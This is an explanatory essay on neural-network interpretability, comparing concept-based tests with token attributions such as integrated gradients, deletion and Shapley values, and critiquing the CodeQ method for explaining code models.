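# Testing neural networks with human-defined concepts and with syntactic features

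## What are concepts and syntactic features, and what does sensitivity mean?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a piece of program code, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. People can describe what the output depends on in two ways. They can refer to the pieces of the input, such as its words, its symbols and their order, or to ideas of their own that they then look for in the network, such as "harmful request". For example, *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors of harmful prompts with the pair "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread". The two requests share four of their five words and nearly all of their grammar ("a bread" is slightly off in English), but their meanings are very different. If a chatbot refuses the first request and answers the second, it may have responded to the word "bomb" or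 to the danger of the request, and the refusal alone doesn't show which.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. If each word counts as one token, both requests have five. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those below it and mixes in information from other tokens, so the vector for "bomb" comes to reflect "how to make" as well. The vector that a layer produces for an input is the layer's activation. In the base version of BERT, an early language model, each layer produces 768 numbers per token (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*). The last activation determines the output, which can be treated here as a single score for refusing. Since every step is arithmetic, software can also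 compute how steeply that score rises or falls as any one number in the network changes. The full list of these slopes is the gradient.

An analysis by input pieces measures how the score depends on tokens or other syntactic features. A syntactic feature is any property of the input's form that one can identify without knowing what the input means, such as a word, the word order, the template "How to make a ...", the formatting, or a grammatical category. For the pair above, we know before running the model that any difference in score comes from swapping "bomb" and "bread", because the prompts are otherwise identical. In an analysis by concepts, the researcher specifies a concept such as "harmful request", looks for a trace of it in the activations, and measures whether the score depends on that trace. A model that refuses whenever "bomb" occurs and a model that refuses harmful requests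 behave alike on this pair. However, the first would refuse a question about how bomb disposal squads work and answer a request for a poison recipe, while the second would do the reverse.

### How people specify a concept

Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. Its example is the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. The definition also includes units that people have no name for, which tests with human-defined concepts will necessarily miss. For a concept to count as human, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) requires only that at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it.

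Before a named concept can be used in a test, someone has to specify which inputs fall under it. Three common ways to do this are with a set of examples, labels on a dataset, or a rule.

Specifying a concept with examples takes the least work, because the researcher doesn't have to define it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) suggests specifying "curly" with pictures of hairstyles and textures, and some of its concept sets contained just 30 images from a search engine. But the pictures also contain features that the concept's name doesn't mention. When the researchers specified "CEO" with photographs and ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to it, the top three were all pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the photographs.

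A label is a judgment that a person or program has attached to each item in a dataset, such as "this sentence is in the past tense" or "this review complains about the service". Labels cover far more cases than a folder of examples, but they depend on who or what assigned them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, labelled sentences for tense with a parser and simple heuristics. Their labels matched those of an existing benchmark 89% of the time, so two reasonable procedures disagreed on about one sentence in ten, even for a property as simple as tense.

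Defining a property by a rule removes that disagreement. For example, a variable is "in scope" at a given line of a program if that line may use it, and a compiler can check this and get the same result every time. Cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program, is another such property, and *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (2023) uses it to test what the activations of code models contain. Unfortunately, few of the concepts that people worry about have such a rule, and nobody has written one for "harmful request".

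Freiesleben relates this to the old philosophical distinction between extensional and intensional definitions. "Metro" can be defined extensionally, by pointing to every metro system, and "tree" can be defined intensionally, by conditions such as having a stem, growing roots and being made of wood. A concept set of 30 images is an extensional definition that omits nearly all of the concept's instances, so anything else those images have in common can be mistaken for part of the concept.

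Under these procedures, syntactic features can also count as concepts. A loop, for example, is a stretch of code that repeats. Programmers invented and named the category, anyone can collect examples of it, and a parser finds it by rule, so it qualifies as a concept in every way just described. It is also a node in the abstract syntax tree, the tree of grammatical units into which software parses a program. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Code* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) included loops in its tests of code models, and *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022) lists loops as "syntax types", along with assignments, function calls and if statements. In research on human language, Sajjad and colleagues likewise count any group of words with a shared linguistic property as a concept, whether the words end in "ed", are gerunds or name cities. In their sample sentence, the word "receives"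 has a suffix label, a part-of-speech label and a semantic label.

Concepts and syntactic features overlap, so it is more useful to ask what we need to know to decide whether an example has a given property. A program's form alone is enough to tell whether it contains a for-loop, but not whether it repeats a calculation, since a function that calls itself can do that without a loop. A researcher who wanted examples of repetition but collected 30 programs with for-loops would have specified a syntactic feature by accident.

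### Three meanings of sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when one thing changes, and the statement is empty until it includes what changed and by how much. It helps to cut the network in two at some layer. Let g be the lower part, which turns the input x into an activation a = g(x), and let h be the upper part, which turns the activation into the output:

output = h(g(x))

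*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the same split as a bottom part followed by a top part. The researcher chooses the layer at which to split the network. "Sensitivity" can then refer to three different quantities.

The input derivative, ∂h(g(x))/∂xᵢ, is the slope of the output with respect to one part of the input while the rest stays fixed. For an image, xᵢ is the value of a pixel. Text tokens are discrete, with no intermediate values between "bomb" and "bread", so in practice xᵢ is a number in the vector that represents a token.

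The directional derivative leaves the input alone and moves the activation. It needs a direction v in activation space, for instance one that separates the activations of harmful requests from those of other requests (a concept activation vector, or CAV), and it gives the rate at which the output changes along that direction:

lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

Here ∇h(a) is the gradient of the upper part, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Kim and colleagues present this quantity as the concept-level counterpart of the pixel derivative.

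The finite difference, h(g(x′)) − h(g(x)), is the change in output when the whole input x is replaced by an edited version x′, such as the request with "bread" in place of "bomb".

The chain rule relates the two derivatives: ∂h(g(x))/∂xᵢ = ∇h(a) · ∂g(x)/∂xᵢ. The input derivative is therefore the slope of h in activation space along ∂g(x)/∂xᵢ, the direction in which changing xᵢ moves the activation. The two derivatives agree if ∂g(x)/∂xᵢ equals v, but there is no general reason why changing one pixel, or one number in a token's vector, should move the activation exactly along the "harmful request" direction.

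Small numbers show how far apart the three can be. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, discuss the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the input derivative is therefore 0, even though moving from 0 to 2 took the output all the way from 0 to 1. (Confusingly, they give the name "Sensitivity" to a requirement that this result violates: a feature whose change alters the prediction must get a score other than zero.)

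The function can be split into g(x) = ReLU(1 − x) and h(a) = 1 − a. At x = 2, the activation is 0 and the output is 1. Raising x from 0 lowers the activation, so the direction for "more x" is v = −1, and the directional derivative along it is +1. Editing x from 2 to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.5, while editing it from 2 to 1.5 changes nothing. For the same model and input, sensitivity is therefore 0 if measured by the derivative with respect to x, 1 if measured by the directional derivative, and −0.5 or 0 if measured by editing x. The directional derivative measures the effect of a tiny step to an activation just below zero, which no input can produce because ReLU never outputs a negative number.

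The three measurements can even differ in sign. Suppose the lower part computes two numbers, g(x) = (x, x²), and the upper part combines them as h(a₁, a₂) = 3a₁ − a₂. Suppose also that a researcher's concept direction is v = (0, 1), which changes only the second number. At x = 1 the output is 2, and the three measurements are as follows.

| Measure | What changes | By how much | Effect on the output |
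|---|---|---|---|
| Input derivative | x | a tiny step up from 1 | +1 per unit |
| Directional derivative | the second activation only | a tiny step up from 1 | −1 per unit |
| Finite difference | x | from 1 to 2 | 0 |

All three results are correct. Reporting only that the model was "sensitive to x" or "negatively sensitive to the concept" would leave out the part that matters. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a similar point that scores for input features are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, including the reference input used for comparison. Common references include a vector of zeros, a blurred image and a paraphrase. In the bomb request, one could replace "bomb" with "bread", "weapon" or a blank, and each edit may give a different finite difference.

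A finite edit has the advantage that both inputs can really occur, but it tends to change several things at once. Replacing "bomb" with "bread" removes the danger but also changes the topic and spelling, so a different output shows sensitivity to the edit, not necessarily to harmfulness.

### Encoding and reliance

A network can encode a concept without relying on it. It encodes a concept if someone can read the concept from its activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property. It relies on a concept if changing only that concept changes the output. In terms of the split, encoding concerns only g, while reliance also involves h. Suppose g produces two numbers and h uses only one of them. A probe can read the unused number perfectly, but changing that number never affects the output. Freiesleben accordingly says that part of a model "represents"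 a concept only if it becomes active for instances of the concept and manipulating that part also changes the concept's role in the prediction.

Trained networks can carry information that their task does not require. In 2020, Ravichander and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Although c was irrelevant to the answer, a probe could still identify which strings contained it, with accuracy well above chance. They also trained networks on sentence pairs in the past tense only, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes recovered tense from these networks with roughly 80% accuracy, about as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of that accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors with which the networks started; with random starting vectors, it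 fell to a little over 60%. The experiments varied what the training task required, but the researchers did not change the tense information inside a trained network to see whether its output changed.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, intervened on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, gives each patch its own vector, and keeps one extra summary vector for the final answer. They trained it to count black shapes, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. In the final layers, a probe could recover the total count from the vector of a patch containing a shape, with more than 90% accuracy. But when they replaced a shape's vector in those layers, during a run on a one-shape image, with the same shape's vector from a run on a two-shape image, the network still answered "one". In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly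 from these patches, yet the same replacement changed the answer from one to two.

This result comes from one small network and a set of synthetic images, but it shows that encoding and influence can each occur without the other. It also shows why a claim about reliance should specify a place in the network. The model as a whole relies on the number of shapes, since counting is all it does, but one late copy of that number has no effect, apparently because the summary vector no longer uses the vectors that contain it.

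In large language models, the gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output can be a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into thousands of simpler components, to identify which components the probe relied on. Removing components that mattered to the probe but ranked low in their influence on the model's True/False answer flipped 6% of the answers. Removing components that ranked high on both counts flipped between 13% and 27%, depending on how many were removed, and removing random components flipped 1%. The contrast was weaker, 8.5% against 12.2%, when the components were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports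 a comparable difference between models. In Qwen3 14B, the relation between a term and its parent category was often readable, but the directions that carried it had only weak control over the words the model predicted. Two Llama models scored relatively well on both readability and control.

Tests of reliance can also miss a concept that the model uses. Barez and colleagues point out that if someone removes a concept from the activations and the output stays the same, the model may still be using a second copy of the concept or another route through the network.

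## What can attributions to single tokens show?

An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to an output. If a chatbot refuses "How to make a bomb", an attribution method scores each of the five words, and a high score for "bomb" suggests that this word contributed to the refusal. This doesn't require collecting examples of harmful requests first. But "contributed" is vague, and each of the four most common methods calculates it differently.

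### Four ways to score a token

Gradient saliency uses the input derivative. Each token has one slope for every number in its vector, and the researcher has to combine these slopes, for instance by multiplying each one by its number and adding the products. The method takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the text is. Its weakness is that the slope can be zero, as on the flat stretch we saw in the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

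Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to fix this. The researcher picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and moves from it to the real input x in a straight line. The score is the average slope along the way, times the distance:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the baseline, a property called completeness. The calculation usually takes 20 to 300 gradients, although a translation model needed up to 1,000. For images, the baseline can be a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used vectors of zeros, which don't correspond to any actual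 word, reasoning that unimportant words tend to have small vectors after training.

The most direct method is token deletion, which means running the model again without a token to see what changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with sentences from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. "Masterpiece" and "dreadful" were among the ten most important words for all three of their networks. Testing every token in a text of n tokens takes n + 1 runs. The baseline is the text with the token removed or replaced by a blank, and either version may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

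Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Start with an empty text, add the tokens one at a time, and note how much the output changes when token i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that this is the only way of dividing the output among the features in which the scores add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. Exact scores require running the model on 2ⁿ versions of the text, more than a million for 20 tokens, so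 in practice software samples them. To handle absent tokens, Lundberg and Lee average the output over plausible values, but their practical shortcuts often treat features as independent of each other, even though words in a sentence are not independent.

Good formal properties don't settle which method to use. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves called a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then established uniqueness under different sets of requirements.

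### "Not smart" in numbers

Suppose a model scores the sentiment of "not smart". In this invented example, it outputs 0 with neither word, −0.1 with "not" alone, 0.6 with "smart" alone and −0.5 with both.

Deleting "not" moves the output from −0.5 to 0.6, so "not" contributed −1.1. Deleting "smart" moves it from −0.5 to −0.1, so "smart" contributed −0.4. These add up to −1.5, three times the actual output, because each deletion undoes the same negation and the method counts it twice.

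The Shapley values average each word's effect over the two possible orders. "Not" changes the output by −0.1 if it comes first and by −0.5 − 0.6 = −1.1 if it comes second, which averages to −0.6. "Smart" changes it by 0.6 if it comes first and by −0.5 − (−0.1) = −0.4 if it comes second, which averages to 0.1. The two values sum to −0.5, as they should, because that is the total change from both words.

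The gradient methods also need outputs for words that are partly present. The simplest smooth function through the four points is −0.1a + 0.6b − 1.0ab, where a and b run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present). Its slopes at the full input match the deletion scores, and its average slopes along the path match the Shapley values. Real networks rarely behave this simply between the four points, so the methods tend to disagree more than they do here.

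| Method | Baseline | Work for n tokens | "not" | "smart" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | none | one run and one backward pass | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | usually zero vectors | usually 20 to 300 gradients | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Token deletion | text without the token | n + 1 runs | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Shapley values | a stand-in for each absent token | 2ⁿ runs, fewer with sampling | −0.6 | 0.1 |

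None of these scores shows that "not" reverses "smart". Imagine a cruder model that treats "not" as a nasty word worth −0.6 and "smart" as a nice one worth 0.1, and simply adds them. Its Shapley values for "not smart" are also −0.6 and 0.1. To tell the two models apart we need the interaction, which is the part of the output that the words produce only together:

v(both) − v("not") − v("smart") + v(neither) = −0.5 + 0.1 − 0.6 + 0 = −1.0

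For the cruder model, the same sum is 0. The Shapley values do not show this difference because each is the word's own effect plus half of the interaction, which gives −0.1 − 0.5 for "not" and 0.6 − 0.5 for "smart".

A Shapley value can be zero even for a word that matters. If "smart" alone scored 0.5 and the pair −0.6, the value for "smart" would be exactly 0, yet deleting the word would still move the output by 0.5. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for methods that satisfy completeness and a linearity condition, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. For reasonably rich classes of models, someone who sees only these scores can't be sure of beating a random guess about whether the output rises or falls as a feature changes near the input. This standard is demanding because the guarantee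 has to hold for every model in the class, but their experiments on eight ordinary datasets found failures too. They advise deciding which question one has and querying the model repeatedly about it, which here would mean deleting "smart" to see how the output changes.

Double negatives cause the same problem in real models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although masking "never" alone made the model's prediction negative. Earlier methods that scored combinations could handle about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 because it assumes that few combinations matter and searches for those. On long inputs, it reproduced the models' outputs under random masking up to 20% more faithfully than single-word scores did.

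### Are salient sets of tokens concepts?

The interaction formula extends to a set S of any size. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, score each set by

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′), summed over all subsets S′ of S

so that whatever the smaller sets already account for drops out. In "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" together push the output towards the meaning "calm down", and removing any one of them removes the effect. Ren and colleagues call a set with a large effect an "interactive concept".

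Ren and colleagues proved that these effects, added up, reproduce the network's output on every one of the 2ⁿ masked versions of an input. This would be true of any function, so it is not strong support. In our two-word example, for instance, there are four effects (counting the empty set) to match four outputs. The researchers also found by experiment that most effects are close to zero, and that 10 to 100 sets were enough to approximate most of the networks. In small networks trained to judge sentiment or grammaticality, the large effects often belonged to recognisable phrases. The effects also exposed errors, such as a network that had learned to count the grammatical phrase "she was" against a sentence. The number of sets needed depends partly on the baseline values for masked words, which the researchers tuned to reduce that number.

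In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) asked whether the score might be "just a mathematical transformation". They reasoned that real concepts should recur across inputs and across networks, and should push consistently towards one class. In their experiments, 30 to 100 sets covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient sets in a category. Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient sets were also salient in another network for the same task, compared with under 5% for random sets. These regularities weakened when they trained networks on wrong labels or noisy inputs. When colour alone solved an image task, the networks mostly stopped combining image regions. This is decent evidence that the sets reflect something the networks learned, but Li and Zhang ran these tests on tables, images and 3D shapes, not on text. For the 3D shapes, people had already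 divided each motorbike into parts such as "light" and "front wheel", so they had supplied much of the meaning before the method was applied.

In language models, the sets can look much less like concepts. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, typically found 50 to 150 salient sets per prompt, and the sets that different models shared tended to be small. One set consisted of "virtually" and "virginia", which together raised the score of the next token "min". The effect on the output is real, but it's hard to say what concept the pair would represent. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), a paper from the same line of research, acknowledges that no theory guarantees that such sets match concepts in human cognition.

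The more basic problem is that a salient set only lists words in one input, while a human-defined concept comes with a rule or a set of examples for deciding new cases. "Take it easy", "relax" and "no need to panic" express the same idea but have no words in common. Finding an effect for the first phrase doesn't show whether the model treats the other two the same way. To find out, someone would have to group the phrases under a name and test the group.

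Even for fixed words, the effects can be fragile. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, asked models which of four animals does not lay eggs. They then changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the surrounding template, which doesn't alter what a person means by "does not lay eggs". In one case the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. In examples where the answer stayed the same, the effects of 60% to 80% of the salient sets still reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Across 50 open models, larger models and instruction-tuned models were generally more stable.

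### Redundant words, split words and single inputs

Deletion scores can also miss important words when they are redundant. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) gives the example "The girl is happy and excited", where either adjective is enough to make the sentence positive. If the output is 1 with either word or both, and 0 with neither, deleting just one of them changes nothing. Both words therefore get a deletion score of 0, even though the sentence's sentiment depends entirely on them. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, the same as for "not smart", although one pair is redundant and the other is a negation. For this reason, Lou and colleagues score "or" relations separately from "and" relations.

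Redundancy also makes attributions unstable across training runs. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Retraining with a different random seed can reverse the order of two such features up to half the time. Averaging over 25 or more models nearly removes the reversals but leaves equivalent features tied. In their survey, 68% of 77 public datasets had unstable rankings. The survey covered conventional datasets, not chatbots, though near-synonyms in text are an obvious case of correlated features.

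Tokens aren't always words, either. Qin and colleagues note that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s" while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole, so they scored words instead of tokens to compare models.

Each attribution applies to one input. Li and colleagues averaged deletion scores over all sentences containing a word, which gives a more general result but combines different uses of the word. For example, "happy" in "happy ending" may describe the plot without evaluating the film.

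### Do the scores depend on what the model learned?

A highlighted word or image region can look convincing even if it doesn't reflect what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer and working down. An attribution that explains what the network learned should change when the weights do. Attributions from plain gradients changed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture for a network with random weights. That picture resembled the output of a simple edge detector. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible as the weights were scrambled, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, but the pattern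 of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost at once. A second test, with networks trained on shuffled labels, gave similar results.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. In its test images, only one of two objects determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. This is arguably the better test, since the correct answer is known in advance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses weight randomisation, but only as a complement to other checks. Sarpong and Commey call passing such tests necessary but not sufficient, because a score can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

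Large language models are harder to test because a chatbot outputs a whole text, not a score. A common solution is to fix the model's original response and measure how probable it remains as parts of the prompt are removed. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values still lack a well-founded theory for such open-ended text. There is also no settled ranking of methods. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masked tokens in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found its own new method more faithful than integrated gradients and several others. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) used four measures of faithfulness on six models, but only seven prompts. Methods that spread their scores differently also keep different amounts of text, which can distort the comparison. When *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM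 Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) held that amount equal, some methods picked out a compact set of words sufficient for the output, some favoured broader evidence, and some gave high scores to nearly everything. In all of these tests, the output may drop after a deletion because the damaged input is unlike the model's training data, a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017.

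### Finding cues that nobody named

Token scores can reveal cues that nobody was looking for, which tests with human-defined concepts cannot do. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to predict what type of answer a question calls for. Integrated gradients identified "how many" as a cue for a numeric answer, as expected, but also "charles" as a cue for a yes/no answer in the question "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish ?" A researcher listing concepts to test for this task might include dates, quantities and places, but probably not the name Charles.

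The same approach helped them find a flaw in a network for chemistry. They noticed that several atoms in a molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours, and discovered that the network wasn't fully combining information about atoms with information about the bonds between them. Li and colleagues used deletion to look for words that mislead a model. Removing "revelatory" from "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" made their network better at recognising the review as negative, which suggests that it had trouble with praise inside a negative review.

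A cue found this way is also easy to check. One can replace "charles" with "robert" or "susan", ask the same question about many other players, and see whether the prediction changes.

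## Does grouping tokens into named categories reveal concepts?

Token scores from thousands of inputs are hard to interpret, because scores for "charles" in one question and "how many" in another don't reveal a general pattern. One remedy is to sort the tokens into named groups and total the scores for each group. Program code suits this method because a parser can identify every token's grammatical role by rule, without hand-labeled examples.

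CodeQ, a method introduced by Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025) in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*, labels each influential token with a category and then counts the categories over many of a code model's outputs. In one case, the model wrote the keyword "else", and two of the most influential tokens were "if". Both came from an English description of the program, although a programmer would expect an earlier "if" in the code to be responsible. A list of tokens without categories would not have shown this.

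### How CodeQ works

CodeQ begins by looking for a "rationale", the smallest set of earlier tokens from which the model would still predict the same next token. If the model produced token wₜ, and w_r stands for the earlier tokens in a set r, the rationale is

r̂ = the smallest r such that argmax_w P(w | w_r) = wₜ

The condition says that wₜ must remain the model's top prediction when it sees only the tokens in r. With 100 earlier tokens there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets to check, so CodeQ uses a greedy shortcut that Keyon Vafa and colleagues devised for text. It starts with an empty set r⁽⁰⁾ and keeps adding the token j that makes wₜ most probable:

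r⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ᵏ⁾ ∪ {argmax_j P(wₜ | w_(r⁽ᵏ⁾ ∪ {j}))}

The greedy search stops once wₜ is the top prediction. It doesn't always find the smallest set, because scoring one token at a time misses the combined effect of tokens, as with "not smart". For example, "else" might have a probability of 0.2 given only a line break and 0.1 given only "if" or only "return", but be the top prediction given "if" and "return" together. The search would take the line break first and might then need all three tokens, when "if" and "return" would be enough.

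Code models are not trained on programs with most of the tokens missing, so Palacio and colleagues trained their Python model for another 60,000 steps while dropping half of the tokens at random. But the rationales then describe the retrained model, which may behave differently from the original.

The next step maps tokens to about thirty categories. A parser finds each token's place in the abstract syntax tree, which gives it a category such as "loops", "conditional" or "punctuation". For the English in comments, strings and names, a language toolkit supplies word classes such as "noun" or "particle" (a small word like "at"). A table of which token influenced which then becomes a much smaller table of which category influenced which, and the order of the tokens is lost.

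Finally, CodeQ combines the tables from many outputs into one, using an average, a median or whatever other summary the user prefers.

Palacio and colleagues demonstrated this on two models. The first, CodeParrot-small, has 110 million parameters and writes Python. They gave it four sets of 100 prompts: partial methods, partial methods with an English description, descriptions with only the method's first line, and descriptions alone. They took 30 samples for each prompt, for 12,000 outputs in total, although 30 samples from one prompt are not 30 independent observations. The second model has 400 million parameters and writes tests for Java methods. For this model, the categories were places in the file, such as the method under test or the constructor of its class.

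On its first attempt, CodeParrot-small solves only 3.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. Its behavior is therefore poor evidence about the coding models people use in 2026.

### Does the model favour syntax?

"Errors" was the most frequent category among the rationales, and "expression", "punctuation", "structural" and "identifier" were also near the top. Modal verbs, pronouns and particles were near the bottom. Categories that Palacio and colleagues regard as more meaningful, such as "bool", "conditional" and "assert", were also less frequent. The researchers conclude that CodeParrot-small shows a "strong reliance on shallow syntax over deeper semantics".

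This conclusion is doubtful because raw counts depend on how common each category is. Python is full of brackets, commas and colons, and has few assertions, so even a method that picked tokens at random would make the model appear to rely on punctuation. Palacio and colleagues describe no correction for this. The invented numbers below, for 100 rationale tokens chosen from a context of 1,000, show how much a correction could matter.

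| Category | Tokens in the context | Tokens in rationales | Share of rationales | Chance that a token is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 300 | 24 | 24% | 8% |
| Conditionals | 20 | 6 | 6% | 30% |
| Everything else | 680 | 70 | 70% | 10% |

Punctuation marks are chosen four times as often as conditional tokens in total. But an individual conditional token is nearly four times as likely to be chosen as an individual punctuation mark, and three times as likely as the average token. The same data could therefore suggest that the model relies more on shallow syntax, if we compare counts, or that it is especially sensitive to program logic, if we compare rates.

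The same objection applies to Palacio and colleagues' finding that the models shifted from syntactic cues to English ones as the prompts changed, which they describe as an adaptive strategy. A prompt with an English description contains more English tokens to choose from. To show that the models adapted, one would need to find that English tokens became more likely to be chosen, not just more numerous.

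They also found that loops tended to depend on loops, and they point to a cause in the method. The parser assigns categories by position in the syntax tree, so a new token and the tokens just before it often get the same label because they belong to the same loop. The finding may therefore mean little more than that nearby tokens matter.

The large "errors" category is even harder to interpret. A Python parser can't parse English, so it can mark a description of what the program should do as an error, which puts the most meaningful part of the prompt in a category treated as meaningless. Palacio and colleagues checked this by separating the descriptions from the code, and report that the overall distribution barely changed. But it is still unclear what the "errors" are. Some may be the model's own mistakes, since it writes bad code.

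The choice of which categories count as semantic is also questionable. The results table puts "structural" in the semantic group, although the name suggests the opposite, and moving it would change both groups' totals. "Expression" is classed as meaningless, although programs do much of their calculating in expressions. Palacio and colleagues also suggest a plug-in that would warn developers when a variable name such as "filter_and_return_odds" had heavily influenced the output. They treat this influence as a syntactic bias, but a human programmer would also use that name to understand what the code is for.

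"Conditional" and "assert" are syntactic features, just like "punctuation". Even a properly corrected count would only compare how much the model relies on different syntactic features, and couldn't show whether it followed the program's logic.

A few unusual cases may also be enough to make a rare category look important, because the scores of rare categories varied more. Palacio and colleagues highlight that particles such as "at" can strongly affect the conditionals that the model writes, but particles were among the rarest rationales and had minimal influence in the prompts without English descriptions.

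### Less entropy and a stronger signal

Palacio and colleagues offer two numbers in support of grouping. One is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Grouping the tokens reportedly cut the entropy roughly in half, to about 9.9 bits.

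Merging outcomes can never raise entropy, however, whatever the groups are. For a token X with category f(X),

H(X) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X))

and the last term, the uncertainty about the token once its category is known, cannot be negative. Eight equally likely tokens have an entropy of 3 bits. Sort them into two groups of four and the entropy is 1 bit, whether the groups follow grammar or the alphabet. So the reported drop does not validate the categories. A fairer test would be whether they predict which tokens end up in a rationale better than random groups of the same sizes do.

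The figure of 9.9 bits is also puzzling, because a distribution over thirty categories can have an entropy of at most log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. For the prompts that were cut-off methods, Palacio and colleagues report 9.74 bits, but their counts per category give an entropy of about 3.0 bits. The distribution may range over pairs of categories, one that influenced the model and one that the model wrote. The 900 possible pairs allow at most 9.8 bits, which is still slightly less than 9.9. And if one member of the pair has an entropy of only 3.0 bits, the pair can have at most 3.0 + 4.9 = 7.9 bits. It is therefore unclear what the distribution ranges over.

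The other number, signal strength, is the median probability, which was below 0.012 for single rationale tokens and about 0.07 for categories, roughly six times as high. Averaging alone can produce such a rise. For example, nine tokens with a probability of 0.01 and one with 0.6 have a median of 0.01 but an average of 0.069, and putting them in a category reveals nothing new about the model. This explanation is at least plausible, because most token probabilities in the study were close to 0.01 and a few were much larger.

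### What programmers thought of the explanations

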